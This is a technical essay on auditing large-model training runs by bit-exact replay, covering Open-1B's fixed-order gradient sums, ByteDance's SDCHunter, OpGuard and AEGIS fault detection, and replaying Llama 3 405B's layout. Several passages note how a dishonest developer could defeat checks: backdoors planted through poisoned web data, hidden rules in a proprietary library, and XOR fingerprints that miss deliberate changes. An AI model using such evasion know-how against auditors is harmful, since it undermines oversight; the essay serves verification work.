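1. The device loads the windows of the current rank, runs its six micro-batches, and adds up their gradients, each multiplied by 1/6.
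2. It adds the rank's gradient to a running sum for the node. GPU 0 starts this sum, and GPUs 1 to 7 follow.
3. After GPU 7, the device multiplies the running sum by 1/8. This is the node's gradient, and it goes on a stack that handles the sum over nodes.
4. After rank 47, the device completes the sum over nodes and multiplies it by 1/6.

The device then clips the gradient, updates the weights with Adam, and compares its state hash with the published one.

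On the cluster, each GPU adds up only one slice of the gradient. Every slice uses the same order of addition, so the single device can add whole gradients and still repeat the original additions exactly for each entry. No sum depends on how the software packs the gradients, so an Open-1B replay doesn't need a bucket list like EasyScale's.

A replay on one device doesn't have to hold 48 gradients at once. A complete FP32 gradient has a calculated size of 6.4 GB, and while looping over a node's GPUs, the device needs to hold only the current rank's gradient and the running sum. Limiting memory is harder when summing over nodes, because the cluster pairs the gradients differently than a running total would.

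### Adding six nodes on a stack

Donaghy and colleagues sum the six node gradients with what they call a binary-carry fold, which adds blocks of equal size as soon as they are available. Storing all six gradients and pairing them at the end would take 39 gigabytes. In the fold, each new node gradient is a block of one. If the top block on the stack also has one node, the device adds the two into a block of two. If the next block down also has two nodes, the device adds those two blocks into a block of four, and so on, like carrying a digit in binary.

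For the six nodes of the actual run, this works as follows, where 0–3 is the sum of nodes 0 to 3 in the cluster's pairing.

| Node finished | Additions | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 + 1 | 0–1 |
| 2 | none | 0–1, 2 |
| 3 | 2 + 3, then 0–1 + 2–3 | 0–3 |
| 4 | none | 0–3, 4 |
| 5 | 4 + 5 | 0–3, 4–5 |
| end | 0–3 + 4–5 | total |

The fold holds at most three node gradients at a time, just before the additions for nodes 3 and 5. For eight nodes the maximum would be four, and each further doubling of the node count adds one. The software writes waiting blocks to disk, so only the two gradients it is adding have to be in memory.

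The published description is inconsistent about the last row. When several blocks remain at the end, the device starts with the largest according to the text, but with the smallest according to the pseudocode. This doesn't affect the run, because six nodes leave only two blocks and a + b always rounds to the same number as b + a. Seven nodes would leave blocks of four, two and one. If these hold 2²⁴, 1 and 1 for some entry, starting with the largest gives 2²⁴ and starting with the smallest gives 2²⁴ + 2. Anyone writing an independent replay program for such a run would have to check the code for the correct order.

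### What the fixed order costs

To measure the overhead, Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data stream with ordinary PyTorch in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. The table compares the two versions on one to six nodes, without state hashing. The last two columns give the time for the all-reduce between nodes.

| Nodes | PyTorch, tokens per second | Open-1B, tokens per second | Slowdown | NCCL all-reduce | Fixed-order all-reduce |
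|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8× | – | – |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5× | 485 ms | 548 ms |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8× | 767 ms | 1,218 ms |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2× | 798 ms | 2,824 ms |

At the PyTorch speed in the bottom row, I calculate that the whole run would have taken about four days instead of 27.8. The slowdown shrinks with more nodes mainly because the poor network between them slows the faster program more. On a better network, it would probably stay closer to 6.8. These figures are much worse than the 67 per cent in *Verde*, probably in part because the baselines differ. *Verde* measured RepOps against PyTorch in FP32, whereas Donaghy and colleagues used a heavily optimized BF16 version.

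Most of the slowdown comes from the kernels. Rhyner and colleagues report a slowdown of only 2 per cent for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, a library for training large models, but that mode makes repeated runs match only on the same hardware in the same layout. An inspector who owns the same type of GPU as the developer doesn't need results that also match on a laptop, so the most useful part of Open-1B for them is its collectives, which could in principle be combined with faster deterministic kernels.

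Those collectives also slow training. At six nodes, the fixed-order all-reduce takes 3.54 times as long as NCCL's, because each exchange sends a GPU's whole slice of the gradient and because six is not a power of two, which requires extra exchanges. The extra two seconds matter little in a 28-second step. But a step in the PyTorch version takes about 4.2 seconds, so they would lengthen it by nearly 50 per cent, assuming the all-reduce doesn't overlap with other work. With four nodes, the same calculation gives a slowdown of about 9 per cent. A developer who wants a replayable run without a large slowdown would therefore do better with a power-of-two number of nodes.

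State hashing takes about another 6 seconds per step, regardless of the number of nodes, because each GPU always hashes one-eighth of the state. At six nodes this is 21 per cent of the step time, which works out to about 5.6 days over the whole run. The delay comes from copying the state out of the GPU to hash it on the host machine. Donaghy and colleagues plan to hash on the GPU instead, which they expect to remove nearly all of this delay.

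Using 8-bit integers also affected the model. Donaghy and colleagues chose them because their reproducible BF16 kernels were even slower, taking about 12 times as long as PyTorch on one node. In an early attempt, the 8-bit training became unstable. The standard remedy is to round up or down at random, but that would have required a reproducible random generator inside the optimizer. They instead recalculated the spacing of the 8-bit values from the weights at every step. This stabilized training, but the final loss was still about 0.2 nats (units of prediction error) higher than with PyTorch. Because training took so much compute, they also used only a tenth of the data used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a common set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

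The same table lets us estimate an inspector's waiting time. Eight H100s process 42,100 tokens per second, so one should process about 5,260. At that speed, a step of 4.72 million tokens takes about 15 minutes, compared with 28 seconds on the cluster. This estimate leaves out hashing and writing to disk, and Donaghy and colleagues give no timing for a replay on one device. In the last tenth of the run, where they doubled the batch, a step would take half an hour. Repeating all 400 billion tokens would take one H100 about 880 days.

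### How much of the run an outsider can check

Donaghy and colleagues call the run "fully auditable" and say that their software can check any step. But to replay step 4,250, an inspector needs the exact state after step 4,249, and the nearest earlier checkpoint is from step 4,200. The inspector can use the state hash for step 4,249 to check a copy of that state, but cannot reconstruct the 16-gigabyte state from the hash. The paper does not explain how the audit software obtains the missing state.

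The inspector could replay the 49 steps in between, which would take about 12 hours on an H100. In the worst case there are 99 such steps, and a check that should take 15 minutes takes about a day. Alternatively, someone else could supply the state, and the inspector could compare it with the published hash before starting. In *Verde*, the companies in dispute produce the states themselves by re-running a stretch of training and saving more checkpoints. An Open-1B inspector would need the developer, or another volunteer who has already replayed the relevant stretch, to regenerate states on request.

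Many auditors covering the whole run together can avoid this problem by each replaying 100 consecutive steps instead of one. Each auditor can start from a published checkpoint and compare 100 hashes along the way, so no computation is wasted. Replaying 100 steps takes about 25 hours on an H100, and considerably longer on the consumer hardware that Donaghy and colleagues have in mind.

The evidence that replays match comes only from restarts. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and each new segment began from the latest checkpoint. The cluster therefore repeated some steps, and Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes of those steps to validate each restart. If every restart went back to the most recent checkpoint, the cluster repeated fewer than 600 steps in total, under 1 per cent of the run. These steps are a good test of run-to-run determinism under realistic conditions,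 including failures, but they provide little evidence that a replay on one device would match.

In their comparison of earlier systems, Rhyner and colleagues note that Open-1B's reproducibility is claimed for any device count but that "no replay on a different device count is reported". The Open-1B paper confirms this. All three stages of training used 48 GPUs, so the repeated steps did too. Donaghy and colleagues also ran their code on one, two and four nodes, but only to measure its speed. They describe the single-device algorithm in detail and have released it, and the argument that it reproduces the cluster's additions is sound for six nodes. But a mistake in one rarely used branch of the code would be enough to change a hash, and a few published single-device matches would have been easy to produce.

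The claim that the run is bit-exact "independent of device count" holds only for the inspector, who can use any number of devices as long as they imitate six nodes of eight GPUs. If the developers, Donaghy and colleagues, had trained on 24 GPUs instead, the weights would have differed in their last bits. Rhyner and colleagues likewise write that reproducing a workload on other hardware does not by itself make it independent of the layout.

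The published algorithm ends with the averaged gradient, but the training step then clips that gradient using a norm summed over eight GPUs' shares. Donaghy and colleagues don't describe the order of that sum, though it could affect the weights only on the 343 steps when clipping took effect. Their code also skips five updates whenever the norm exceeds 5. This happened twice, and an inspector who starts a replay during one of these pauses has to know that updates are being skipped.

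Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, which is awkward for a run that anyone is supposed to be able to verify. If the library contained a hidden rule that altered the weights, the original run and the replay would both apply it, and the hashes would match. An inspector can guard against large manipulations by comparing each operation with its ordinary PyTorch counterpart, but a comparison with a tolerance could miss the small manipulations that bitwise replay was meant to catch. Replaying the run with an independent library that implements the same rules would be a more convincing check.

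The library also changes over time. Gensyn warns users of its inference tool, which relies on RepOps kernels, that some records made with older versions may fail to verify with the current one. Release 0.6.0, for instance, changed the last bits of an RMSNorm kernel's output, and Open-1B uses the same type of normalization. Inspectors therefore need the version the developer trained with, and someone has to keep it working for as long as anybody might want to check the run.

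If every hash matches, the inspector knows that the weights came from the published data and code, with no extra training examples. Donaghy and colleagues present this as a way to detect backdoors, and it works for backdoors planted through undisclosed data. But an attacker could also have planted poisoned documents on the public web before the datasets were collected. A replay would reproduce their effect, and the inspector would have to find the documents by reading or filtering 400 billion tokens.

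### Models split across GPUs

The audit algorithm processes the ranks one at a time, as EasyScale does, so it also relies on data parallelism. Splitting the layers into pipeline stages would add only one sum across ranks, for the gradient norm.

Replaying a run that used tensor parallelism would require a different program, which finishes one layer for all ranks of a group before it starts the next. A device with enough memory could run it. During training, the cluster would also have to do the additions inside each layer in a fixed order. If Open-1B's 24 layers had been split by tensor parallelism, with two such additions per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, every micro-batch would have involved 96 of them. Each would delay the layers computed after it, whereas the run's all-reduce between nodes adds gradients only after the backward pass. The replay has to split each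 matrix as the original run did, unless the developer uses exact summation, which makes the order irrelevant.

The model also has to fit in the device's memory. Open-1B's weights take up 3.2 gigabytes in BF16 and a gradient takes up 6.4, which many consumer GPUs can hold. In the same formats, a model with 70 billion weights would need 140 gigabytes for the weights and 280 for each gradient. The inspector would then have to split the replay over several GPUs or move parts of the model in and out of memory, while still reproducing the additions of the original layout.

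## SDCHunter: replaying production steps at ByteDance with the layout kept

When a model is too large for one device, an inspector has to replay it on a group of GPUs that divide its layers and matrices as the original run did. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, already replays training steps this way on its production clusters to find faulty chips. These chips can return wrong numbers without raising any error, a problem called silent data corruption. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe SDCHunter, the system they built to find such chips.

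SDCHunter matters for inspection because it gives large developers a practical reason to make training repeatable and to keep the tools to repeat it. It also reveals a cause of mismatches other than rounding or fraud. If a faulty chip corrupted a step of an honest run, healthy machines will not reproduce the recorded weights.

### GPUs that fail without an error

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Engineers had caught ten in offline tests that ran real training workloads and thirteen during live training. Some faults crashed the job with misleading errors. In one mixture-of-experts model, a GPU miscalculated while assigning tokens to experts, and the job crashed a few operations later with an error message that pointed to correct code. Other faults only disturbed the loss. Engineers restarted one job repeatedly from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked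 in runs 1 and 2, was normal in runs 3 and 4, and spiked again in runs 5 and 6, at different steps than in the first two runs. An ordinary coding error would usually appear at the same step each time.

Tests before the GPUs went into service caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40 per cent appeared about a year later. Whether a faulty GPU gives a wrong result depends on the operation, the number format and the input values. One GPU got FP32 matrix products wrong only for inputs in certain ranges, and its errors were smaller than 0.001. Clock speeds, temperature limits and the memory's error counters did not indicate a problem.

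Generic stress tests therefore miss most defective GPUs. Of the three that Zheng and colleagues tried, the best found 37.5 per cent and the worst 20 per cent. Replaying the workload that raised the alarm is more effective, because the chip runs the same operations on the same values as when it failed. Even so, some faults rarely recur. The share of replays that produced a wrong result ranged from 100 per cent on the worst GPUs to one in a hundred million. Engineers would need about 300 million replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the rarest fault at least once.

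### Getting the same bits in the same layout

Engineers can recognize a faulty GPU by its output only if all healthy GPUs produce bit-identical results. Zheng and colleagues found that they often don't, even with identical code and data. For instance, a failed network card can make NCCL switch to another algorithm or number of channels. When the researchers trained the same configuration on five network topologies, the loss curves diverged.

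Zheng and colleagues also tested how cluster size affects the loss, which matters for replays on fewer machines. They ran one training configuration on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs including a faulty one, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Changing the cluster size shifted the loss more than the faulty GPU did, so comparing losses alone could not have distinguished a faulty GPU from a change in cluster size. They attribute the effect of cluster size to the training framework, which chooses a different parallel layout and merges operations differently at each scale.

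SDCHunter therefore keeps the layout of the original run and changes only the number of data-parallel groups, the sets of GPUs that each hold one copy of the model. Within each group, the pipeline stages, tensor-parallel split, kernels and message order stay the same.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a related project at ByteDance and the University of Michigan, lists settings that make two runs comparable bit for bit. The table summarizes these settings, and its last column gives their consequences for an inspector.

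| What can vary | How the developer fixes it | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers and data order | Set all seeds, and save the generator states and the data loader's position in each checkpoint | The complete checkpoint |
| Choice of kernel | Turn on PyTorch's deterministic algorithms, turn off automatic tuning, and give NVIDIA's matrix library a fixed workspace | The same GPU type and library versions |
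| Precision of matrix products | Turn off TF32, a faster mode that shortens FP32 inputs | The same setting |
| Attention and expert routing | Use variants that add in a fixed order | The developer's own kernels |
| Collectives | Pin the algorithm, protocol, topology and packing of gradients into buckets | The same layout and pinned values |

SDCHunter uses similar settings. Zheng and colleagues also rewrote kernels whose results depended on timing, such as those that route tokens to experts. During training, SDCHunter records the order of messages between GPUs so that a replay can follow it. ByteDance leaves these settings on for production training because otherwise a replay would use different kernels from the original run.

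These settings guarantee little beyond run-to-run determinism. PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees the same results only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). If an operation has no deterministic version, PyTorch stops with an error. Zhou and colleagues add that NVIDIA's matrix library gives reproducible results only with the same software version, GPU architecture and number of processor blocks on the chip. An inspector therefore can't substitute a cheaper card from the same generation if it has fewer blocks.

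### What determinism costs

Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training cuts debugging time by 70 per cent and changes the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent. Rhyner and colleagues report a 2 per cent change for Megatron Core, and Donaghy and colleagues' run was about five times slower than ordinary PyTorch.

The gap between 0.01 and 2 per cent is hard to explain, though ByteDance writes many of its own kernels and may have made the deterministic ones as fast as the others. Zheng and colleagues don't name the models or cluster sizes behind their figure, so outsiders can't tell how well it would apply to another developer's software. Either slowdown is too small to be a good reason for a developer to refuse replays.

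Attention is one operation that takes effort to make deterministic. *DASH* (2026), which proposes a faster deterministic attention, measured how much the gradient varied when the same backward pass ran ten times. For the causal attention that language models use, the largest deviation averaged 0.00049 with ordinary kernels and was zero with deterministic ones. Existing deterministic kernels take extra time or memory because they read some of the data twice or store partial results and add them in a separate step.

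Other large developers have made the same choice as ByteDance. Zhou and colleagues cite PaLM, an earlier Google language model whose training could resume from any checkpoint with bitwise identical results. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) wrote its own deterministic kernels to make results bitwise reproducible across training and inference (the use of a trained model). Its larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as Open-1B. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training software as deterministic from end to end.

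DeepSeek's kernels are also batch-invariant, so the output for one sequence doesn't depend on which other sequences the GPU processes with it. This could help an inspector whose GPUs have less memory, because smaller micro-batches would leave each sequence's results unchanged. But smaller micro-batches would still change how the gradients are grouped when they are summed, so the inspector has to keep the original micro-batches for a bitwise match.

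### From the whole cluster to one group

SDCHunter searches for a faulty GPU in two replays. Suppose a run uses 8,192 GPUs in 64 data-parallel groups of 128. When something suspicious happens, SDCHunter splits the cluster into two halves of 32 groups. Both halves load the last checkpoint and train on the same data, so each group in one half should produce the same numbers as its twin in the other. SDCHunter hashes the results that GPUs already pass between pipeline stages and compares the twins' hashes.

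If one pair disagrees, a third group on spare healthy machines repeats the work to show which twin is wrong. Engineers then remove the group whose result differs from the other two and restart training on the remaining machines. This replay takes fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour. In tests with models of 50 and 150 billion weights on 128 and 512 GPUs, the hashing added 1.1 to 3.9 per cent to the training time. Hashing every intermediate result instead made training about four times slower.

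The suspect group and one healthy group then repeat the problematic step, and this time SDCHunter hashes the results of every layer. The first hash that differs between the groups identifies the operation that went wrong and the GPU that performed it. In the example, the replay uses 256 GPUs, about 3 per cent of the cluster.

A single group can do this because data-parallel groups don't depend on each other until they add up their gradients. If the developer had recorded a hash of each group's gradient during the run, an inspector could use the same property and would need only 128 GPUs instead of 256. The inspector would load the weights, process one group's share of the batch in the original layout, and compare the hash of the resulting gradient with the recorded one, which would replace the healthy reference group.

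But this would check only one of the 64 groups that contribute to the step. If a developer had slipped undeclared text into one group's data, replaying a randomly chosen group would have a 1 in 64 chance of catching it. Replaying one group would never catch a developer who had added the gradient of an undeclared 65th group to the sum. To check the sum, the inspector has to compute the gradients of all 64 groups, for example by replaying them one after another on the same 128 GPUs.

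SDCHunter also doesn't have to reproduce the original weights, because it only checks whether the two halves of the cluster agree with each other. Each half adds up 32 gradients instead of 64, so its weights should differ from those of the original run after the first step. An inspector, however, has to match the developer's record and therefore needs all 64 gradients.

SDCHunter has performed well in production. Zheng and colleagues credit it with 40 cases, which they describe as incidents in one place and as defective GPUs in another. They report that it finds every confirmed defective GPU, but this can overstate the detection rate because it leaves out any defective GPUs that nobody noticed. When they planted errors, SDCHunter found 91 per cent of them, on average three steps after the error occurred.

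### Finding the first operation that differs

OpGuard, the project that published the settings, looks more broadly at why two training runs differ when they should be the same. It compares a suspect run with a reference run, either a repeat of the same job or a version with one feature switched off. OpGuard first runs a short trial of each to identify the operations they share, such as a normalization step or an attention block. During the actual runs, it computes a 32-bit fingerprint of the data entering and leaving each of these operations. It then matches up the two lists of fingerprints and reports the first pair that differs. Barring a rare fingerprint collision, everything before that point is identical in both runs, so the fault lies at or just before the reported operation.

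ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 production problems that simpler methods had failed to solve. One affected a vision and language model that trained on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, the gradient norm became abnormal, and engineers spent five days on experiments without finding the cause. OpGuard led them to it in about 15 minutes. PyTorch's kernel for the gradient of the embedding table (the matrix that turns tokens into numbers) contained a race condition, meaning that its result depended on which thread finished first. The bug had changed a few values on one GPU. The kernel was seven years old, and other projects still use it.

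This case provides some of the best evidence that runs of this size are repeatable. Zhou and colleagues plotted the faulty run against a correct one. The loss was identical at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081, because the bug had just occurred. If the software had not been deterministic, rounding differences would have hidden a difference this small.

The same team also tested OpGuard with the determinism settings turned off. It pinpointed only 10 of the 20 bugs when they accepted differences of up to 0.00001, and 7 when they accepted differences of up to 0.001. These results give some idea of what an inspector could miss by tolerating small deviations.

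Two other bugs on the list would have caused trouble in a replay. In one, a job that resumed from a checkpoint diverged immediately because the software had reset a counter in the optimizer. Any replay from such a checkpoint would fail, even on the original cluster. In the other, two types of machine used different reduction trees, so their gradient sums differed although neither was faulty.

Zhou and colleagues measured a slowdown from fingerprinting of 25 to 45 per cent in the standard debugging mode and 80 to 95 per cent when OpGuard covers every operation. A lighter version runs during production jobs, checks only communication boundaries, and slows those jobs by about 1 per cent or less. ByteDance used this version to find 21 machines that corrupted data, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks.

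But an inspector could not rely on these fingerprints against a dishonest developer. OpGuard combines all the data by XOR, under which two identical changes cancel out. Flipping the same bit in two 32-bit words leaves the fingerprint unchanged, and so does swapping two rows of a matrix. Zhou and colleagues accept this because hardware faults and bugs aren't designed to avoid detection. For an inspection, the developer would have to record cryptographic hashes instead, which take longer to compute.

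OpGuard can also compare runs with different degrees of tensor parallelism. In this mode, each GPU does the whole unsplit computation while simulating one of several tensor-parallel ranks, and the results match those of a run without tensor parallelism bit for bit. The simulated run doesn't compute the partial sums that a real tensor-parallel run adds up, so an inspector with a smaller cluster can't use this mode to reproduce the weights of a declared run that split its matrices.

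### Checks that fit into idle time

SDCHunter starts after something has gone wrong. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, another ByteDance system, which looks for corrupted results while training continues. AEGIS first picks out suspicious results with tests that take little compute, then recomputes those results while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for another pipeline stage.

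For matrix products, the cheap test uses the identity

(A · B) · 1 = A · (B · 1),

where 1 stands for a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by this column adds up each of its rows. Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these two numbers also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip computes 23 instead of 22, the first pair of sums becomes 42 and 41. The test costs little because multiplying a matrix by a single column takes far less work than multiplying two matrices.

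Rounding also makes the two sides differ slightly. Training usually stores the results of matrix products in BF16, and Lei and colleagues found that rounding to this format hid the errors they had planted. GPUs add up the products in 32 bits before rounding the result, so AEGIS takes its row sums at that stage. If the difference exceeds a threshold that adapts to the usual size of the rounding error, AEGIS saves the suspicious row and queues it. The GPU later recomputes the row and compares the bits.

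In a simpler test, AEGIS checks computations that GPUs already repeat. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass. With deterministic kernels, both computations must give the same bits, so AEGIS only has to compare their fingerprints.

Over 35 million GPU-hours of production training, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs and slowed training by 0.86 per cent. To keep the slowdown this small, it ran the matrix test on only a sample of the operations. Comparing repeated computations found 12 of the 18 incidents. Only three caused visible failures, such as a loss that was no longer a number, and the others would probably have gone unnoticed. Lei and colleagues looked for missed cases by other means and found one more faulty GPU. They also tested eight machines with known faults that had passed screening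 before joining the training cluster. AEGIS detected all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostics detected two.

AEGIS provides little evidence against a cheating developer, because the developer controls both the chips and the checks. It can still help an inspector. If the developer detects a corrupted step during training, goes back to the last good checkpoint and repeats the step, the final record contains fewer steps that nobody else can reproduce. This requires a restart, which the inspector has to be able to follow in the record.

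### When an honest run fails the replay

The figures from AEGIS allow a rough estimate of how often an honest run would fail a replay. Fifteen silent incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is about one per 2.3 million. A run on 10,000 GPUs for 60 days uses 14.4 million GPU-hours, so without such a system it would contain about six. Each would cause only its own segment to fail a replay, since later segments start from recorded states that already include the error. If six of the run's 1,000 segments are corrupted, an inspector who replays 60 at random has a 30 per cent chance of picking at least one of the six.

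The true number could be higher or lower. AEGIS found 13 of its 18 incidents in the first half of the deployment, before engineers had removed most of the faulty GPUs, so a well-maintained cluster should have fewer. But one faulty GPU can corrupt many steps before anyone notices. Either way, an inspector who treats every mismatch as a false declaration will eventually accuse an honest developer.

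The inspector should repeat the replay on other machines of the same kind, because its own GPUs may be faulty or a kernel may contain a race condition like the one in the embedding table. If the inspector's replays disagree with each other, the mismatch with the record is not evidence about the developer. If they agree with each other but not with the record, either a chip corrupted the original step or the declaration is false. Repeating the replay on healthy machines doesn't show which of these happened. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure in a run on 1,024 machines that didn't recur when engineers replayed it on 512, because the faulty machine was not among them.

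To tell a GPU fault from undeclared training data, the inspector has to find where the replay and the original run first differed. A fault starts in one operation on one GPU and spreads, while undeclared data would already differ at the input. Disputes are usually narrowed down as in the scheme of Arun and colleagues, where both parties repeat the disputed stretch and record more hashes. That fails here because a developer who repeats a corrupted step on healthy GPUs gets the same result as the inspector, which doesn't match the developer's original record. Only hashes from the original run can help, such as those that SDCHunter computes at pipeline boundaries. The developer therefore has to record them for every step, before anybody knows which ones will matter.

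The faulty GPU is the other piece of evidence. Lei and colleagues reproduced every incident that AEGIS detected, each on the GPU where it had happened, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. A developer who blames a chip should therefore be able to hand it over, and the inspector can rerun the disputed operation on it many times. In one case that Lei and colleagues examined, the errors appeared in runs of four neighbouring entries at regular intervals, and all came from one part of the chip. If the chip repeats an error of this kind in the operation where the record and the replay first differ, the developer's explanation is credible.

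A chip that passes a test is much weaker evidence about whether a fault occurred than a chip that fails one. Some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied would have needed millions of replays to fail again. One faulty GPU that Lei and colleagues studied passed every offline test after a reboot and failed again a month later. An honest developer may therefore be unable to prove that a fault occurred. A dishonest developer could claim a fault that never happened and, if an inspector accepts the claim without the chip or the original hashes, alter a handful of steps in every run.

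## Llama 3 405B: what a smaller cluster would have to reproduce

Meta trained Llama 3 405B with 128 GPUs in each data-parallel group. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the run. Few developers have documented a run of this size so thoroughly, though the model is more than two years old and its 405 billion weights are about a quarter as many as the largest DeepSeek V4 has. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains why Meta's engineers chose this layout and how they debugged it.

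Nobody has published a replay of any part of the Llama 3 405B training run. Outsiders could not attempt one, because Meta released the finished weights but not the training data or the intermediate states. Still, the published layout is detailed enough to work out what an inspector with 128 or 64 GPUs would have to reproduce, and roughly how much compute that would take.

### The declared layout

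Meta changed the layout as training progressed. Its report lists three configurations, all with about 16.8 million tokens per step.

| GPUs | Tensor shards | Context shards | Pipeline stages | Data-parallel groups | Tokens per sequence | Sequences per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 8,192 | 32 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 8,192 | 16 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 131,072 | 16 |

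In the second configuration, eight GPUs split each layer's matrices, and 16 such groups split the layers. These 128 GPUs hold one copy of the model, called a replica, and 128 replicas make up the 16,384 GPUs.

Meta numbered the GPUs by tensor shard first, then by stage, then by replica. Counting from zero, the number of a GPU in the second configuration is

128 × replica + 8 × stage + shard.

GPU 5,000 holds shard 0 of stage 1 in replica 39. An inspector with 128 GPUs can assign each one a fixed shard and stage and have it act as 128 virtual ranks. The inspector's GPU 8 would do the work of the original GPUs 8, 136, 264 and so on, up to 16,264.

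The first two configurations both process 2,048 sequences per step, but the first sums gradients in 64 groups of 32 sequences and the second in 128 groups of 16. This can change the last bits of the gradient, so the inspector must know which configuration each segment used.

### Merging pipeline stages

The model's 126 layers, the embedding table at the start and the output matrix at the end make 128 pieces. Each of the 16 stages holds eight non-adjacent pieces. Stage 0, for example, holds pieces 0, 16, 32 and so on, so every sequence passes through all the stages eight times. This arrangement reduces idle time, as a fraction of useful time, from (p − 1)/m in a simple pipeline to (p − 1)/(v · m), where p is the number of stages, m is the number of micro-batches and v is the number of pieces per stage. With 16 stages, eight pieces per stage and 16 micro-batches of one sequence each, the fraction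 is 15/128, which matches the 12 per cent that Chu and colleagues report.

An inspector can merge pipeline stages without changing any of the sums inside the layers, as in *FlexTrain*. Meta's engineers use this property for debugging. Chu and colleagues write that a parallel run can't match a sequential one bit for bit, because it adds up partial results in a different order. To tell rounding differences from bugs, they make the sequential version add in the same order as the parallel one and then require an exact match. One of their reference versions has no pipeline but processes the micro-batches as the pipeline would. They don't say how this test went for the full model, but an inspector who merges stages needs this kind of test.

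Two kinds of sum cross pipeline stages. One occurs in models that use the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and to predict tokens at the end. The first and last stages each compute a gradient for this matrix, and the run has to add the two. Llama 3 405B probably has separate matrices and so doesn't need this sum, since its published dimensions give 405.8 billion weights with two matrices and 403.7 billion with one.

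The gradient norm is the other sum taken across pipeline stages. Meta's published recipe doesn't mention clipping, but if the run used it, each of the 16,384 GPUs contributed the sum of squares for its slice of the gradient. The inspector would have to cut the gradient into the same slices and add the subtotals in the same order. Adding 16,384 numbers takes almost no time, but the inspector needs the developer to have documented the order.

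The pipeline schedule can also affect the sum, because it determines when the replicas combine their gradients. Suppose replicas a and b each process their micro-batches in two rounds. If they combine gradients only at the end of the step, the sum is

(a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ + b₂),

but if they combine them after each round, it is

(a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂).

The second schedule saves memory, but its sum can round differently from the first. According to Chu and colleagues, Meta either waited until the end of the step or ran all micro-batches in a single round, depending on the number of sequences per replica. Both methods give the first sum, so an inspector can choose another schedule as long as each replica finishes its own sum before combining it with the others.

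### Keeping the tensor shards

The inspector has to keep the eight tensor shards, because another split would produce different partial sums. In a feed-forward block, a matrix turns 53,248 intermediate values per token into 16,384 outputs. Each GPU holds 6,656 of the intermediate values, so it adds up 6,656 products for each output, and a collective operation then adds the eight partial sums.

Rounding differences are larger here than in the gradient sums. Meta adds gradients in FP32, but Chu and colleagues report that the model's own computation and communication use BF16, which has only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can store only even numbers. Suppose GPU 0 has the partial sum 256 and the other seven GPUs each have 1. If a ring starts at GPU 0 and rounds to BF16 at every hop, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 each time, so the total is 256. If the ring starts at GPU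 1, the seven ones first add up to 7, and 7 + 256 rounds to 264. The results differ by 3 per cent, whereas FP32 would give 263 either way.

Four such sums per layer for each sequence, over 126 layers and 2,048 sequences, add up to about a million collectives per step. They are easiest to reproduce on servers with eight GPUs of the original type, running the same version of NCCLX, Meta's modified version of NCCL. The collectives then involve the same number of GPUs and the same message sizes as in the original run. The developer must still have pinned or recorded the collective algorithm.

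An inspector with newer GPUs might want to use fewer shards, because each GPU could hold a larger part of each matrix. In small tests on 2,000 GPUs, Chu and colleagues gained about 10 per cent in speed by going from eight shards to four. But using fewer shards changes the partial sums, so a faithful replay has to keep the original number.

### Keeping the context shards

In the third configuration, 16 ranks share each sequence of 131,072 tokens. Meta cuts the sequence into 32 chunks of 4,096 tokens and gives rank i chunks i and 31 − i. Later tokens take more work because each token attends to all the earlier ones, so pairing early chunks with late ones spreads the work evenly.

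In every layer, each of Meta's ranks collects the keys and values, the two sets of numbers that attention looks up, for the entire sequence, then computes attention for its own tokens only. This adds no sums across ranks in the forward pass. In the backward pass, every rank has a partial gradient for all the keys and values, and a reduce-scatter adds the 16 parts. An inspector who replaced this method with ring attention, which Meta does not use, would also break up the sums inside attention.

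Context ranks act as additional data-parallel ranks when computing weight gradients. Each weight's gradient is still a sum over 128 ranks, now made up of 16 context ranks in each of eight replicas.

The context ranks can't run one after another, because they exchange data in every layer. A replica in this phase uses 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 GPUs, so the simplest faithful replay needs an eighth of the original cluster. With 128 GPUs, each one would have to simulate 16 context ranks at once and hold the intermediate results of whole sequences. The inspector could save memory by sending one sequence at a time through the pipeline, but then only one of the 16 stages would work at a time.

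Meta made Llama 3 405B a dense model, rather than a mixture of experts, to keep training stable. To replay a mixture-of-experts run, the inspector would also have to keep the split into experts, because it affects which tokens' gradients are added together and in what order.

### Running the replicas in turn

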